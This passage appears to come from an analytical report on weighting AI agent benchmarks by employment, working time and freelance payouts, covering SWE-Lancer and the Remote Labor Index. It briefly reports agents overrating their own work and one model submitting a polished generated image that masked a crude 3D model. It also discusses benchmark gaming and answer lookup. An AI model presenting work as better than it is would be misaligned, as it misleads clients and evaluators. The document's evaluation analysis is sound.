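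Wang and colleagues' measure of coverage ignores employment. It counts every job family equally, and a benchmark can cover a family with a single matching task. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 families (47.8%) and SWE-Lancer covers 2 (8.7%). All 43 benchmarks together cover 13. GAIA, a set of problems for general AI assistants, ties with GDPval even though its tasks are less closely connected to real jobs. The Remote Labor Index covers 5 families (21.7%), but Wang and colleagues mapped only nine public projects, which are too few to describe the whole benchmark.

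Benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of effective employment. An even split across the 41 skills on the list would give each one 2.4%, so neither skill is unusually rare in people's work. The stronger finding is that benchmarks rarely test interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

### Weighting tasks by how often and how long people do them

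Headcount settles how much an occupation counts, but its workers divide their days among many tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated how often Americans perform each work activity, using O\*NET's survey of how often workers do each task. They converted the survey's answers into times per year, assuming 260 working days of eight hours:

| How often workers do the task | Times per year |
|---|---|
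| Every hour, or more often | 2,080 |
| Several times a day | 780 |
| Every day | 260 |
| More than once a week | 104 |
| More than once a month | 24 |
| More than once a year | 4 |
| Once a year at most | 1 |

They averaged these numbers over the answers for each task, then multiplied by the share of workers who considered the task relevant to their job and by the occupation's employment. They then added up the results for all tasks that involve the same activity. Suppose half the workers in an occupation do a task every day and the other half more than once a week, which averages to 182 times a year. If 80% of workers consider the task relevant and the occupation employs a million people, its workers do the task about 146 million times a year.

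In Tomlinson and colleagues' calculation, an hourly task counts eight times as much as a daily one on frequency. In the GDPval method described earlier, it counts only 1.4 times as much, because that method divides each frequency rating by the maximum of seven, giving an hourly task 1 and a daily task 5/7. Tomlinson and colleagues' numbers are closer to actual frequencies, but they still count occasions instead of hours. For example, answering a phone for one minute every hour takes less time than writing a report for three hours once a day.

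Working-time weights address this by multiplying an occupation's employment by the share of time its workers spend on each task. Anthropic has used them in at least two studies. According to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, a March 2026 study averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighted by their share of working time, then averaged the occupations, weighted by employment.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) weights physical work by working time. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that the paper covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, and weights each task by the time it takes and the number of people the occupation employs. Physical tasks make up 46% of working time, and robots can do 74% of them under at least some conditions, or 34% of all work. Adding language models brings the total to about 80%.

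These weights are close to headcount because the shares of each worker's time spent on different tasks add up to one. An aide and a manager still count equally, and only the way that weight is divided among their tasks changes. To weight by hours, researchers would also have to multiply by weekly hours, so that a 20-hour job counted half as much as a 40-hour one. OEWS can't supply those hours because it counts part-time and full-time jobs alike.

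Weighting by working time instead of wages probably raises the 34%. Anthropic found that workers exposed to robots tend to earn less, so their tasks would make up a smaller share of the wage bill than of working time.

Even so, wages affect whether employers replace workers, because an employer compares the price of a robot with the pay of the person it would replace. Low pay can therefore protect a job that a robot is able to do. Robots can do a third of the work but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A headcount-weighted measure of ability therefore can't be used to forecast how many people will lose their jobs.

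### What happens to physical work

Most agent benchmarks test work done on a computer, but many of the largest occupations are mostly physical. Home health aides and nursing assistants have one of the lowest AI applicability scores in Tomlinson and colleagues' study, at 0.04, compared with 0.38 for media and communication workers. An employment-weighted benchmark has to score the physical work as zero, leave out occupations that involve a lot of it, or count only the digital part of each job.

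Suppose that 40% of the work in the invented economy's occupation A is digital, and all the work in B and C is digital. The agent succeeds on 75% of A's digital work and none of its physical work, so it still succeeds on 30% of A's work overall. The last column shows how much work the agent can do, measured in full jobs.

| Treatment of physical work | Workers' worth of work counted | Score | Workers' worth the agent can do |
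|---|---|---|---|
| Score it as zero | 1,220,000 | 38% | 458,000 |
| Leave out occupations under 60% digital | 220,000 | 72% | 158,000 |
| Count only the digital part of each job | 620,000 | 74% | 458,000 |

The agent can do 458,000 workers' worth of work whether physical work is scored as zero or left out, but the two methods give very different percentages. The 60% threshold that GDPval uses to choose occupations gives nearly the same percentage as counting only digital work, but it misses 300,000 workers' worth of digital work because it excludes occupation A entirely. A benchmark meant to show how many people AI could affect should therefore publish the number of workers alongside the percentage.

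Researchers also disagree about what counts as digital. Wang and colleagues had a language model label every task either digital or physical, so it had to put a staff meeting in one category or the other. Tomlinson and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a task requires touching or moving objects or people. Two human annotators each agreed with the model on more than 180 of 200 tasks, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the "not physical" category is broad enough to include calming an angry customer in person, which an agent that only produces files cannot do.

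Filtering for digital work also shifts weight back toward well-paid occupations. If 88% of management work is digital and 54% of all working time is non-physical, management's share rises from 7% of all jobs to about 12% of non-physical work. This is a rough figure because it combines two studies with different definitions, but the direction is clear. An employment-weighted score on digital tasks can count an office clerk and an executive equally, but it leaves out most of the work of care aides, the largest occupation in the country, because that work is physical.

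## The case for contract payouts: software jobs in SWE-Lancer

Wage bills and headcounts describe whole occupations. They can set the weight of software developers relative to care aides, but they give every hour of a developer's work the same weight. An hour spent correcting button labels counts as much as an hour spent repairing a fault that stops customers from paying. Researchers can divide an occupation's weight among its tasks by frequency or working time, but neither measures how much anyone wants a particular task done.

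The price of a single job reflects the value of that work more closely than a wage does. A client who offers $1,000 for a repair must expect it to be worth at least $1,000, and a freelancer who accepts must be willing to do it for $1,000 or less. An employee's wage meets these conditions only on average, over everything the employee does in a year, including meetings and false starts.

Payouts also involve less estimation than GDPval's dollar values, which are based on estimated hours and typical wages. OpenAI, which used SWE-Lancer in its safety tests of the o3 and o4-mini models, stresses that the benchmark's dollar figure is "the true amount of money previously paid to real freelancers".

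### How SWE-Lancer works

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on this idea. It contains 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. Prices run from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature, so under payout weights the most expensive job counts as much as 640 of the cheapest.

The technology news site The Decoder describes some of the jobs. One of the simpler ones was to remove redundant requests to a server. A freelancer earned $1,000 for fixing a bug that made a user's profile picture look different from page to page. A more complex job was to add video playback to the web, iPhone, Android and desktop versions of an app.

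About half of the tasks involve writing code, which OpenAI labels "IC SWE", for individual contributor software engineering. The model receives a description of the problem, with steps to reproduce it, and a copy of the code from before the original fix. It then has to change the code to fix the problem. Professional engineers wrote end-to-end tests for every task, and reviewers checked each set of tests three times.

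An end-to-end test operates the program as a user would, by controlling a browser with a script. For the profile picture bug, the test logs in, uploads a picture and views it from other accounts. Many other coding benchmarks use unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and a model can sometimes pass unit tests without solving the whole problem. In SWE-Lancer, the model can't see the tests, and it gets credit for the payout only if its code passes all of them.

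In the other half of the tasks, the model acts as a manager and writes no code. It reads several proposals that freelancers submitted for a job, along with the existing code, and picks one. If it picks the same proposal as the original manager, it gets credit for the full price of the job. For a feature that lets iPhone users insert images, for example, the model had to compare how the proposals handled different clipboard formats and how often they would prompt the user for permission.

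The 764 coding tasks are worth $414,775 in total, and the 724 management tasks are worth $585,225. Management therefore makes up 49% of the tasks but 59% of the total payout.

OpenAI published about a third of the tasks as a subset called SWE-Lancer Diamond. At its release, it had 237 coding tasks worth $236,300 and 265 management tasks worth $264,500. Both types paid just under $1,000 per task on average, more than the tasks outside the subset.

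All the public tasks come from one client, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-Lancer*, a version of the benchmark in a UK government collection of AI tests. The client, Expensify, makes an open-source app for tracking expenses. It posted each job at a starting price and could raise its offer if nobody solved the problem.

This works like an auction in which the price rises until someone accepts. Suppose nobody submits an acceptable solution to a job at $1,000 or $2,000, and a freelancer then completes it for $4,000. If enough freelancers saw the earlier offers, then $2,000 was too little for those who could do the work, and $4,000 was enough for at least one of them. Wage surveys don't provide this information about individual tasks.

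### The first results

OpenAI published the first results in February 2025, for models that are now long out of date. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. The table shows its results on the public subset, where "dollars earned" means the total payout for the tasks it completed successfully.

| Type of task | Tasks | Total payout | Share of tasks passed | Dollars earned | Share of payout earned |
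|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 237 | $236,300 | 26.2% | about $58,000 | 25% |
| Management | 265 | $264,500 | 44.9% | about $150,000 | 57% |
| Both | 502 | $500,800 | 36% | $208,050 | 42% |

The model passed 36% of the tasks but earned 42% of the money. Coding and management tasks have almost the same average price, so the mix of types can't explain the gap. Most of it comes from the management tasks, where the model did better on expensive jobs. If its correct choices there had been spread evenly across prices, it would have earned about $119,000 from them instead of $150,000. The $31,000 difference is less than the price of the most expensive job in the full benchmark, so a few correct choices on expensive jobs could account for it. In coding, the model did slightly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones.

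On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned $403,000, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). OpenAI's o1 earned $380,000 and its GPT-4o earned $304,000, according to TechTalks' *Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperforms GPT-4o and o1 in software engineering* (2025).

GPT-4o earned about three quarters as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in total, but it solved only 8% of the public coding tasks, compared with Claude's 26%. The gap in earnings was smaller because most of the money is in management tasks, where GPT-4o chose correctly 37% of the time and Claude 45%. The coding results alone are a better guide to which model could replace a freelance programmer.

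The models often found the faulty part of the code quickly, sometimes faster than a person would, but missed the underlying cause. So their fixes were incomplete and earned nothing. TechTalks reports that giving o1 six more tries nearly tripled the share of tasks it solved.

### Corrections and later scores

In July 2025, OpenAI released a corrected dataset. OpenAI says the update fixed several problems that had affected the dollars earned. It also removed the need for an internet connection during the tests, which had been a major reason results varied between runs.

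The total payout of the public subset fell from $500,800 to $453,800. The $47,000 drop probably comes entirely from coding tasks, because Inspect Evals lists 198 of them instead of 237 but still has 265 management tasks. If so, about $189,000 of coding work remains, and coding lost about a sixth of its tasks but a fifth of its money because the removed tasks paid more than average. The Inspect Evals developers have since excluded three more coding tasks because of faults.

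In the corrected results, two versions of OpenAI's o3 rank differently by money earned than by tasks solved. OpenAI tested several versions, one of which could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This version solved 55% of the coding tasks, more than any other model tested, but earned $76,250. The version OpenAI planned to release, tested without browsing, solved fewer tasks but earned $86,100. The browsing version solved 55% of the tasks but earned only about 40% of the available money, so it did noticeably worse on higher-paying jobs.

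OpenAI's later launch pages give results only for the coding tasks. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists them in dollars. OpenAI switched to percentages in November 2025 with *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) supply the rest of the table.

| Model | Date of launch page | Result on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
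| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | $34,000 |
| o3 | August 2025 | $86,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $112,000 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | December 2025 | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 81.4% |

OpenAI doesn't specify whether the percentages are shares of tasks or of money. They are most likely shares of tasks, in which case the latest scores on this benchmark don't use its prices. The December results also leave out 40 of the original 237 coding problems, which did not run on OpenAI's systems.

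The change of units has already caused confusion. The benchmark-results site LLM Stats ranks GPT-5 first on its *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)* page with 100%, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex with 81.4%. But OpenAI reported $112,000 for GPT-5, about 59% of the $189,000 available.

OpenAI has since left SWE-Lancer out of its main coding results, including the tables for GPT-5.4 and, in July 2026, GPT-5.6. The best score was above 80% and several problems don't run, so the benchmark had little room left to show differences between new models.

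### Full price for a choice

The most questionable design decision is crediting a model with the full price of a job for choosing a proposal. The original client paid that price to have the software written. After the model chooses, someone still has to do the work, and the client still has to pay for it.

A good choice is worth only the difference between the chosen proposal and the one the client would otherwise have picked. One could defend the full price because the client may lose the whole $1,000 if the manager picks a proposal that doesn't work, but the difference is small if the second-best proposal would also have worked. TechTalks notes that in some tasks more than one proposal is technically correct, and the model has to work out from the rest of the code which one the manager preferred.

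A model can also earn money on management tasks by guessing, whereas random code would earn nothing. With four proposals per job, random choices would earn a quarter of the management payouts on average, or about $146,000 on the full set.

Crediting a management decision with less than the job's full price can change the score a lot. Suppose the decision is worth 10% of the price, which is still $100 for a $1,000 job. The management tasks in the original public subset would then be worth $26,450, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have earned about $73,000 out of $262,750. Its share of the money would drop from 42% to 28%, close to its result on coding alone. The 10% figure is as arbitrary as 100%, since no client in the dataset paid a separate price for the decision.

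### One client's prices

The argument for payouts relies on a market in which many buyers and sellers agree on prices, but the public subset has only one buyer, Expensify. If Expensify had paid twice as much for every job, the score would be unchanged. But if it paid extra for urgent repairs, or used the same starting price for small and medium-sized bugs, the weights would reflect those habits. Another company might have ranked the same jobs differently by price.

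Even when a client raises the offer until someone accepts, the final price doesn't depend only on difficulty. A job may go unsolved for a week because it is hard, because few freelancers saw it, or because they were busy with better-paid work, and the price rises in each case. Payouts also have to cover unsuccessful proposals. A freelancer who wins one job in four needs that job to pay for the time spent on the other three proposals, so part of each payout covers work that the client never uses. A job's difficulty for a freelancer may also differ from its difficulty for an AI.

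Jobs had to be finished to have a payout, so the benchmark excludes problems that no one could solve at any price Expensify was willing to offer. It also excludes work that companies rarely give to outsiders, such as planning a product or maintaining a system over several years. A freelance job has to be self-contained enough for a stranger to understand it and decide whether the price is worth it.

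A model that earns 60% of the money in SWE-Lancer can't necessarily do 60% of the freelance software work that clients pay for, let alone 60% of what software developers do, because the benchmark's jobs don't represent the whole market. We can use the prices to weight Expensify's jobs relative to one another, but not to weight Expensify's kind of work relative to everyone else's.

### All or nothing

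A model receives either the full payout or nothing. If its video player works on the web, iPhones and Android but fails on the desktop, it earns nothing. A real client would probably ask the freelancer to fix the fault and still pay for the work. The improvement in o1's results with more attempts suggests that a single attempt understates what a model could earn from such a client, although the client would have to spend time on each round of corrections.

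The tests can also be too lenient. They check what the program does, so they pass code that works but is hard to maintain. A client who expects to build on the code for years might reject it or pay less for it.

All-or-nothing payment matters more when the weights are unequal. A faulty test for a $50 job hardly affects the total, but one for a $32,000 job changes the result by 3.2% of the full benchmark. This may be why OpenAI described the July 2025 corrections in terms of dollars earned.

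### Money that no model received

The money that models "earned" on SWE-Lancer went to freelancers, before any model attempted the tasks. OpenAI is right that the payouts are real prices, but they are prices for human work in a market where clients had no cheap alternative. If an agent could do a $1,000 job for a few dollars, competing suppliers would charge much less than $1,000, and the agent's owner couldn't expect to earn that much.

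The old price is a better guide to what the client could save, but the client also has to find out whether the code works. The benchmark has tests that professional engineers wrote for each job, which an ordinary client would not have. As with GDPval, the saving depends on how often the model succeeds and how much checking costs. Miserendino and colleagues, quoted by TechTalks, acknowledged that most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solutions were wrong and that "higher reliability is needed for trustworthy deployment". A client who had to reject three out of four solutions might have saved nothing. At the success rates of early 2026, the client would have had to reject only about one in five.

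OpenAI says its results are probably lower limits, because better tools and instructions could improve a model's performance. It also warns that scores could be too high, because the tasks come from an open-source project and a model that can browse the web might find hints or even the original solution. OpenAI's staff reviewed the models' work and found no sign that they had searched for the answers. Later models could still have seen the solutions during training, which would inflate their scores even without browsing.

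Revelo, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, has built a small follow-up that avoids some of these problems. Revelo took 20 different jobs from four freelance sites, including Upwork, and kept them private until the evaluation. It still records what the client paid for each job, but weights every task equally in the overall score. With so few tasks, the result could depend on one expensive job if tasks were weighted by payout.

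## Contract payouts across freelance trades: the Remote Labor Index

All of SWE-Lancer's prices are for software work, and all the public ones come from one client. The Remote Labor Index extends payout weights to other trades. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released it in October 2025 with Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. It has 240 freelance projects, worth $143,991 in total, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

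Each project in the Remote Labor Index consists of a written brief, any files needed for the job, and a human professional's finished work. In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic images in two colors of gold. In another, a client needs a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. The agent receives the brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with the professional's.

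The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean cost was much higher, at $632.60, because a few projects were very large. The most expensive cost $22,500, which is 16% of the total for all projects and about 112 times the median.

The stated mean does not match the total, since $143,991 divided by 240 projects is about $600. Mazeika and colleagues probably averaged only the projects they have prices for, which are 95% of the set, or about 228. Dividing the total by 228 gives almost exactly the stated mean. The roughly 12 projects without a price count in a score that weights all projects equally, but have zero weight in a dollar-weighted score.

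### Prices from memory

The researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought copies of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. To set each sample's value in the benchmark, they asked the freelancer what the original job had paid, or what a fair price would be for doing it again from scratch. If a freelancer gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint.

The Remote Labor Index's prices are less reliable than SWE-Lancer's, which are amounts a client paid. Freelancers often rounded their figures, and some prices are estimates for work that no client bought. The researchers also found 33 projects by searching online for good digital work and asking its creators for permission, a price and a completion time.

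The prices come from different years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation. Most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old. If freelance rates rose by 20% between two identical jobs, the later job has 20% more weight. Mazeika and colleagues note that the total probably understates what the work would cost today, but inflation affects a weighted score only because some prices are older than others.

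### Which work could enter

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the projects using Upwork's 64 categories, such as "3D Modeling & CAD" and "Presentation Design". They had considered O\*NET, but its occupations describe the continuing responsibilities of a long-term job, while a freelance project ends when the work is delivered. O\*NET's most detailed list of activities was also unsuitable because it includes entries as general as "Read materials to determine needed actions". Animators, architects and bookkeepers all do that, so a benchmark could cover the activity but little of any one person's work.

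The final projects come from 23 of the 64 categories. The researchers ruled out many of the others in advance because the work didn't suit a standardized test:

| Reason for exclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Needs contact with the client | Tutoring |
| Needs a team | Project management |
| Needs physical presence | Local photography |
| Takes time to show results | Search engine optimization |
| Evaluators can't view it in the grading platform | Back-end and desktop software |
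| Contains personal information | Most legal work |
| AI can already do much of it | Content writing |

The grading platform runs in a web browser, where evaluators can play a video or rotate a 3D model. Back-end development, which is work on the part of a website that runs on the server, produces little that they can see.

The last reason in the table lowers the score directly. If writing makes up 10% of clients' spending, and an agent can do 80% of the writing but only 20% of everything else, it can do 26% of the work by value but would score 20% on a benchmark without writing. The other exclusions could easily raise the score, since an agent that produces a good floor plan from a complete brief might do badly if it had to get the requirements from an undecided client.

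### Four measures of the same work

The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each piece of work, and the majority decides. In the first round, they took 11 minutes on average and agreed 94% of the time. Many failures were easy to spot, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Every project has equal weight, so the $22,500 project counts for 0.4% of the score.

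The second measure is an Elo rating, based on comparisons between two agents' attempts at the same project. Evaluators pick the attempt that is closer to meeting the brief or, if both meet it, the better one. The professionals' rating is fixed at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side. Elo ratings can show progress on projects that no agent has completed, but they don't use project prices.

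The third measure, dollars earned, works as it does in SWE-Lancer. The best agent in the first paper, Manus, earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total available.

The last measure, "autoflation", takes into account what the AI costs to run. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if the client always uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − sum of min(cost(H), cost(AI)) / sum of cost(H)

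Here cost(H) is the professional's price for a project, and cost(AI) is the cost of running the cheapest agent that completes it. If every agent fails, cost(AI) counts as infinite, so the smaller of the two is the professional's price.

Take three invented projects and two agents:

| Project | Professional | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Cheapest method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $100 | $4 | $2 | $2 | 98% |
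| Dashboard | $300 | $20 | Fails | $20 | 93% |
| Animation | $600 | Fails | Fails | $600 | 0% |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $622 | 38% |

Agent 1 has an automation rate of 67% and earns $400, while Agent 2 has an automation rate of 33% and earns $100. Autoflation combines the agents, so it measures how much AI in general can save a client. Here it is 1 − 622 / 1,000, or 37.8%.

If both agents had needed $150 of computing to make the logo, their automation rates and dollars earned would be the same. But the client would hire the designer for $100, so the logo would add nothing to autoflation. Such cases were rare at first, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average.

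The benchmark's public leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a slightly different measure called "cost savings", defined as the percentage reduction in cost averaged across all projects. Taken literally, that gives every project equal weight, so the same three projects, with savings of 98%, 93% and 0%, show an average saving of 64%. The figure is 38% when the expensive animation counts for more than the logo.

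### A price index with a fixed basket

Mazeika and colleagues compare autoflation to the indexes that track the price of a bundle of goods. The comparison is exact. A Laspeyres index, named after a 19th-century German economist, measures how the cost of a fixed basket changes:

price index = sum of (new price × old quantity) / sum of (old price × old quantity)

In the Remote Labor Index, the basket contains one of each project. The old price is what the professional charged, and the new price is the cost of the cheapest method that works. For the three invented projects, the price index is 622 / 1,000 = 0.622. Autoflation is one minus the price index, or 0.378.

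Autoflation is also a weighted average like the other scores discussed so far. Each project's result is the percentage saved on it, and its weight is its share of the original spending:

10% × 98% + 30% × 93.3% + 60% × 0% = 37.8%

The weights stay at 10%, 30% and 60% however cheap the logo and the dashboard become. If the benchmark used current prices, and clients could buy the AI's work at cost, the projects would be priced at $2, $20 and $600, or 0.3%, 3.2% and 96.5% of spending. The same agent, able to do only the logo and the dashboard, would earn 40% of the money at the old prices and less than 4% at the current ones.

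With current prices, AI progress can therefore lower the score. When agents master a kind of work and its price collapses, that work counts for almost nothing in the total, and most of what remains is work they can't do. Old prices avoid this problem, so they are better for tracking AI capabilities over several years. With old prices, the score measures how much agents can now complete of the work that clients used to pay people to do.

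Current prices are better for predicting where the next savings will come from. If the AI's costs halve again, the client saves $11 on the logo and the dashboard together, less than 2% of the current $622. As in the law firm example, the old weights would overstate the value of that improvement.

Neither set of prices shows what happens when clients buy more of the work that has become cheap. Suppose they now order 50 logos, ten dashboards and still only one animation. A Paasche index, which uses the new quantities, gives

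(50 × $2 + 10 × $20 + $600) / (50 × $100 + 10 × $300 + $600) = 900 / 8,600 = 0.105

By this measure prices have fallen by about 90%, compared with 38% for the original basket. But clients ordered 50 logos because they cost $2 each. They would never have spent $8,600 on this work at the old prices, so the 90% overstates their gain. The original basket leaves out whatever the extra logos and dashboards are worth to them.

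The Remote Labor Index doesn't have a single base year, so its old prices partly reflect AI's influence. If image generators had already lowered logo prices by 2025, a logo from that year would have less weight than a similar one from 2021.

Autoflation also depends on what AI companies charge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is lower than for the previous versions. Any project that both versions can finish with the same amount of output became cheaper, which raises autoflation even if the new version completes no additional projects. But a business that resells an agent's work may charge far more than the agent costs to run, and then clients save less than autoflation suggests.

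### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Agents could complete almost none of the projects when the benchmark came out. Thirteen months later, the best agent could complete about two fifths of them.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
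| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 10 of the 240 projects as public examples and planned to score agents on the other 230, but the published rates match whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.

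The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) reported the original figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, in *Import AI 464*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the tests after 218 projects, and the rate would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the others. The revised figure of 15.8% suggests that it completed three of the remaining 22.

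*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from Anthropic's own comparison of the models. Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many projects as either of the other two.

Part of the improvement up to July came from better working conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, and one of the main setups stopped them after an hour by default. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. The center compared the new models with older ones tested under the old conditions, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the models.

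The budget also rose, to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token. The $150 budget is three quarters of the price of the median project. If a client had given Fable 5 all 240 projects and it had used its full budget on each, the bill would have been $36,000. At average prices, professionals would have charged about $23,000 for the 15.8% of projects it completed, so the client would have lost money. Actual costs were lower, because the Center chose budgets that most runs would not exhaust. But autoflation excludes the cost of checking the work and the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects the AI would complete.

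Submissions are hard to check. For an apartment redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did.

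A wrong verdict on an expensive project distorts dollars earned far more than it distorts the automation rate, as with SWE-Lancer's faulty tests. In the first round, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success by hand, which was practical because there were few.

The results published since then don't include dollars earned. Scale AI's leaderboard still defines the measure but lists only automation rates, and the Center's July update gives no dollar figures for the new models.

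The automation rate is a poor guide to the missing figures. Half the projects with a known price cost $200 or less. If Fable 5.2's 99 successes were all in that half, they would be worth at most $19,800, or 14% of the total. If they were the 99 most expensive projects, they would be worth at least 73%. The true share is probably far from both limits, but the successful 41.3% of projects could easily account for 30% or 50% of the money.

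### What the prices add up to

The projects the researchers collected are worth $143,991 in total, but they aren't a representative sample of what clients spend. The researchers posted one job advertisement for each eligible category and accepted any project freelancers offered that passed their checks and that the freelancer had the right to sell. If animators had offered twice as many usable projects, animation would have about twice the weight, even though clients would spend no more on it.

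Mazeika and colleagues argue that their benchmark is much closer to real freelance work than earlier ones, which concentrate on software, research and writing. They estimated the mix of work on Upwork by having a language model sort the names of Upwork's 64 categories into broad types. This counts a category with a handful of jobs as much as one with thousands, and they acknowledge that the jobs themselves lean more toward software than the categories do. Their evidence on project length is better, because they compared the benchmark with 275 completed jobs from a random sample of 60 freelancers and found similar completion times.

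Scoring freelance spending as a whole would require calculating the share of money an agent earns within each category, then weighting the categories by how much clients spend on them. Upwork would have to supply the spending figures. The 240 projects average only about ten per category, so a single large project could determine a category's result. The 41 missing categories would still have no results.

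The payouts are also a poor substitute for wages. The mean price divided by the mean completion time is about $22 an hour, while the average wage in the May 2025 OEWS figures is about $34. Freelancers on Upwork compete with people in countries where pay is much lower, and they cover their own equipment and unpaid time. If a benchmark combined these projects with office jobs weighted by wages, an hour of a freelancer's design work would count for less than an hour of an employee's.

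Employees also do work that no client could order as a finished product. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Hinchcliffe expects AI to disrupt work on a large scale, but he also warns against reading Fable 5.2's 41.3% as the share of jobs that will disappear.

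## The case for equal weights, and how much weighting changes results

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval have dollar values for all or nearly all of their tasks, but neither uses them in its main score. In July, the Center for AI Safety said it would keep the automation rate as the Remote Labor Index's primary metric. $OneMillion-Bench is an exception. According to *JobBench*, that benchmark prices 400 expert tasks by multiplying senior experts' hours by market wages, and scores agents on the share of that work they can reliably deliver.

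Designers who collect prices and then leave them out of the headline have several good reasons.

### Why count every task once?

Anyone can check an equal-weight score. Claude Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% means it completed 38 of 240 projects. To check a dollar-weighted score, a reader would also need each project's price, the source of those prices, and a rule for unpriced projects.

Equal weights also limit how much any one task can affect the result. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed six projects. A lucky attempt or a grading mistake could have added the benchmark's most expensive project, at $22,500. That would have raised Manus's automation rate from 2.5% to 2.9%, but its share of the money from 1.2% to 16.8%.

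Errors in the prices also affect a price-weighted score, but not an equally weighted one. A freelancer who remembers earning $3,000 for a job that paid $2,000 raises that job's weight by half. GDPval's dollar values can contain similar errors because they depend on experts' own reports of how long their work takes.

Concentrated weights also make a benchmark easier to game. If five tasks for general managers carried 16% of GDPval's score, a developer could gain a lot by training a model on the kind of document those tasks involve. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares four ways of combining results by how easily improvements on selected tasks can change a model's rank. For almost all the models tested, ranking by how often a model beats others on individual tasks was harder to manipulate than using the mean, the median or a majority vote. With that method, a developer has to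 improve on a wider range of tasks. The comparison doesn't include economic weights, but the same reasoning counts against them when a few tasks account for most of the money.

Finally, an equal-weight score makes ties visible. On Scale AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two versions of Manus share seventh place with 2.5%, or six projects each. Ranking them by dollars earned would almost certainly break the tie, but only because the projects they happened to complete had different prices. Equal-weight scores are still uncertain, though, and the leaderboard gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate.

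### The Remote Labor Index in projects and in dollars

Mazeika and colleagues published both measures for the first agents they tested, so we can compare the two measures. We calculated the number of projects and the average prices below from their figures, assuming that every completed project had a price.

| Agent | Projects completed | Share of projects | Dollars earned | Share of dollars | Average price of completed projects |
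|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.19% | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.89% | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.82% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.60% | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.36% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.15% | $105 |

Every agent's share of the money is less than half its share of the projects. The ranking also changes, because Grok 4 completed one more project than GPT-5 but earned $322 less.

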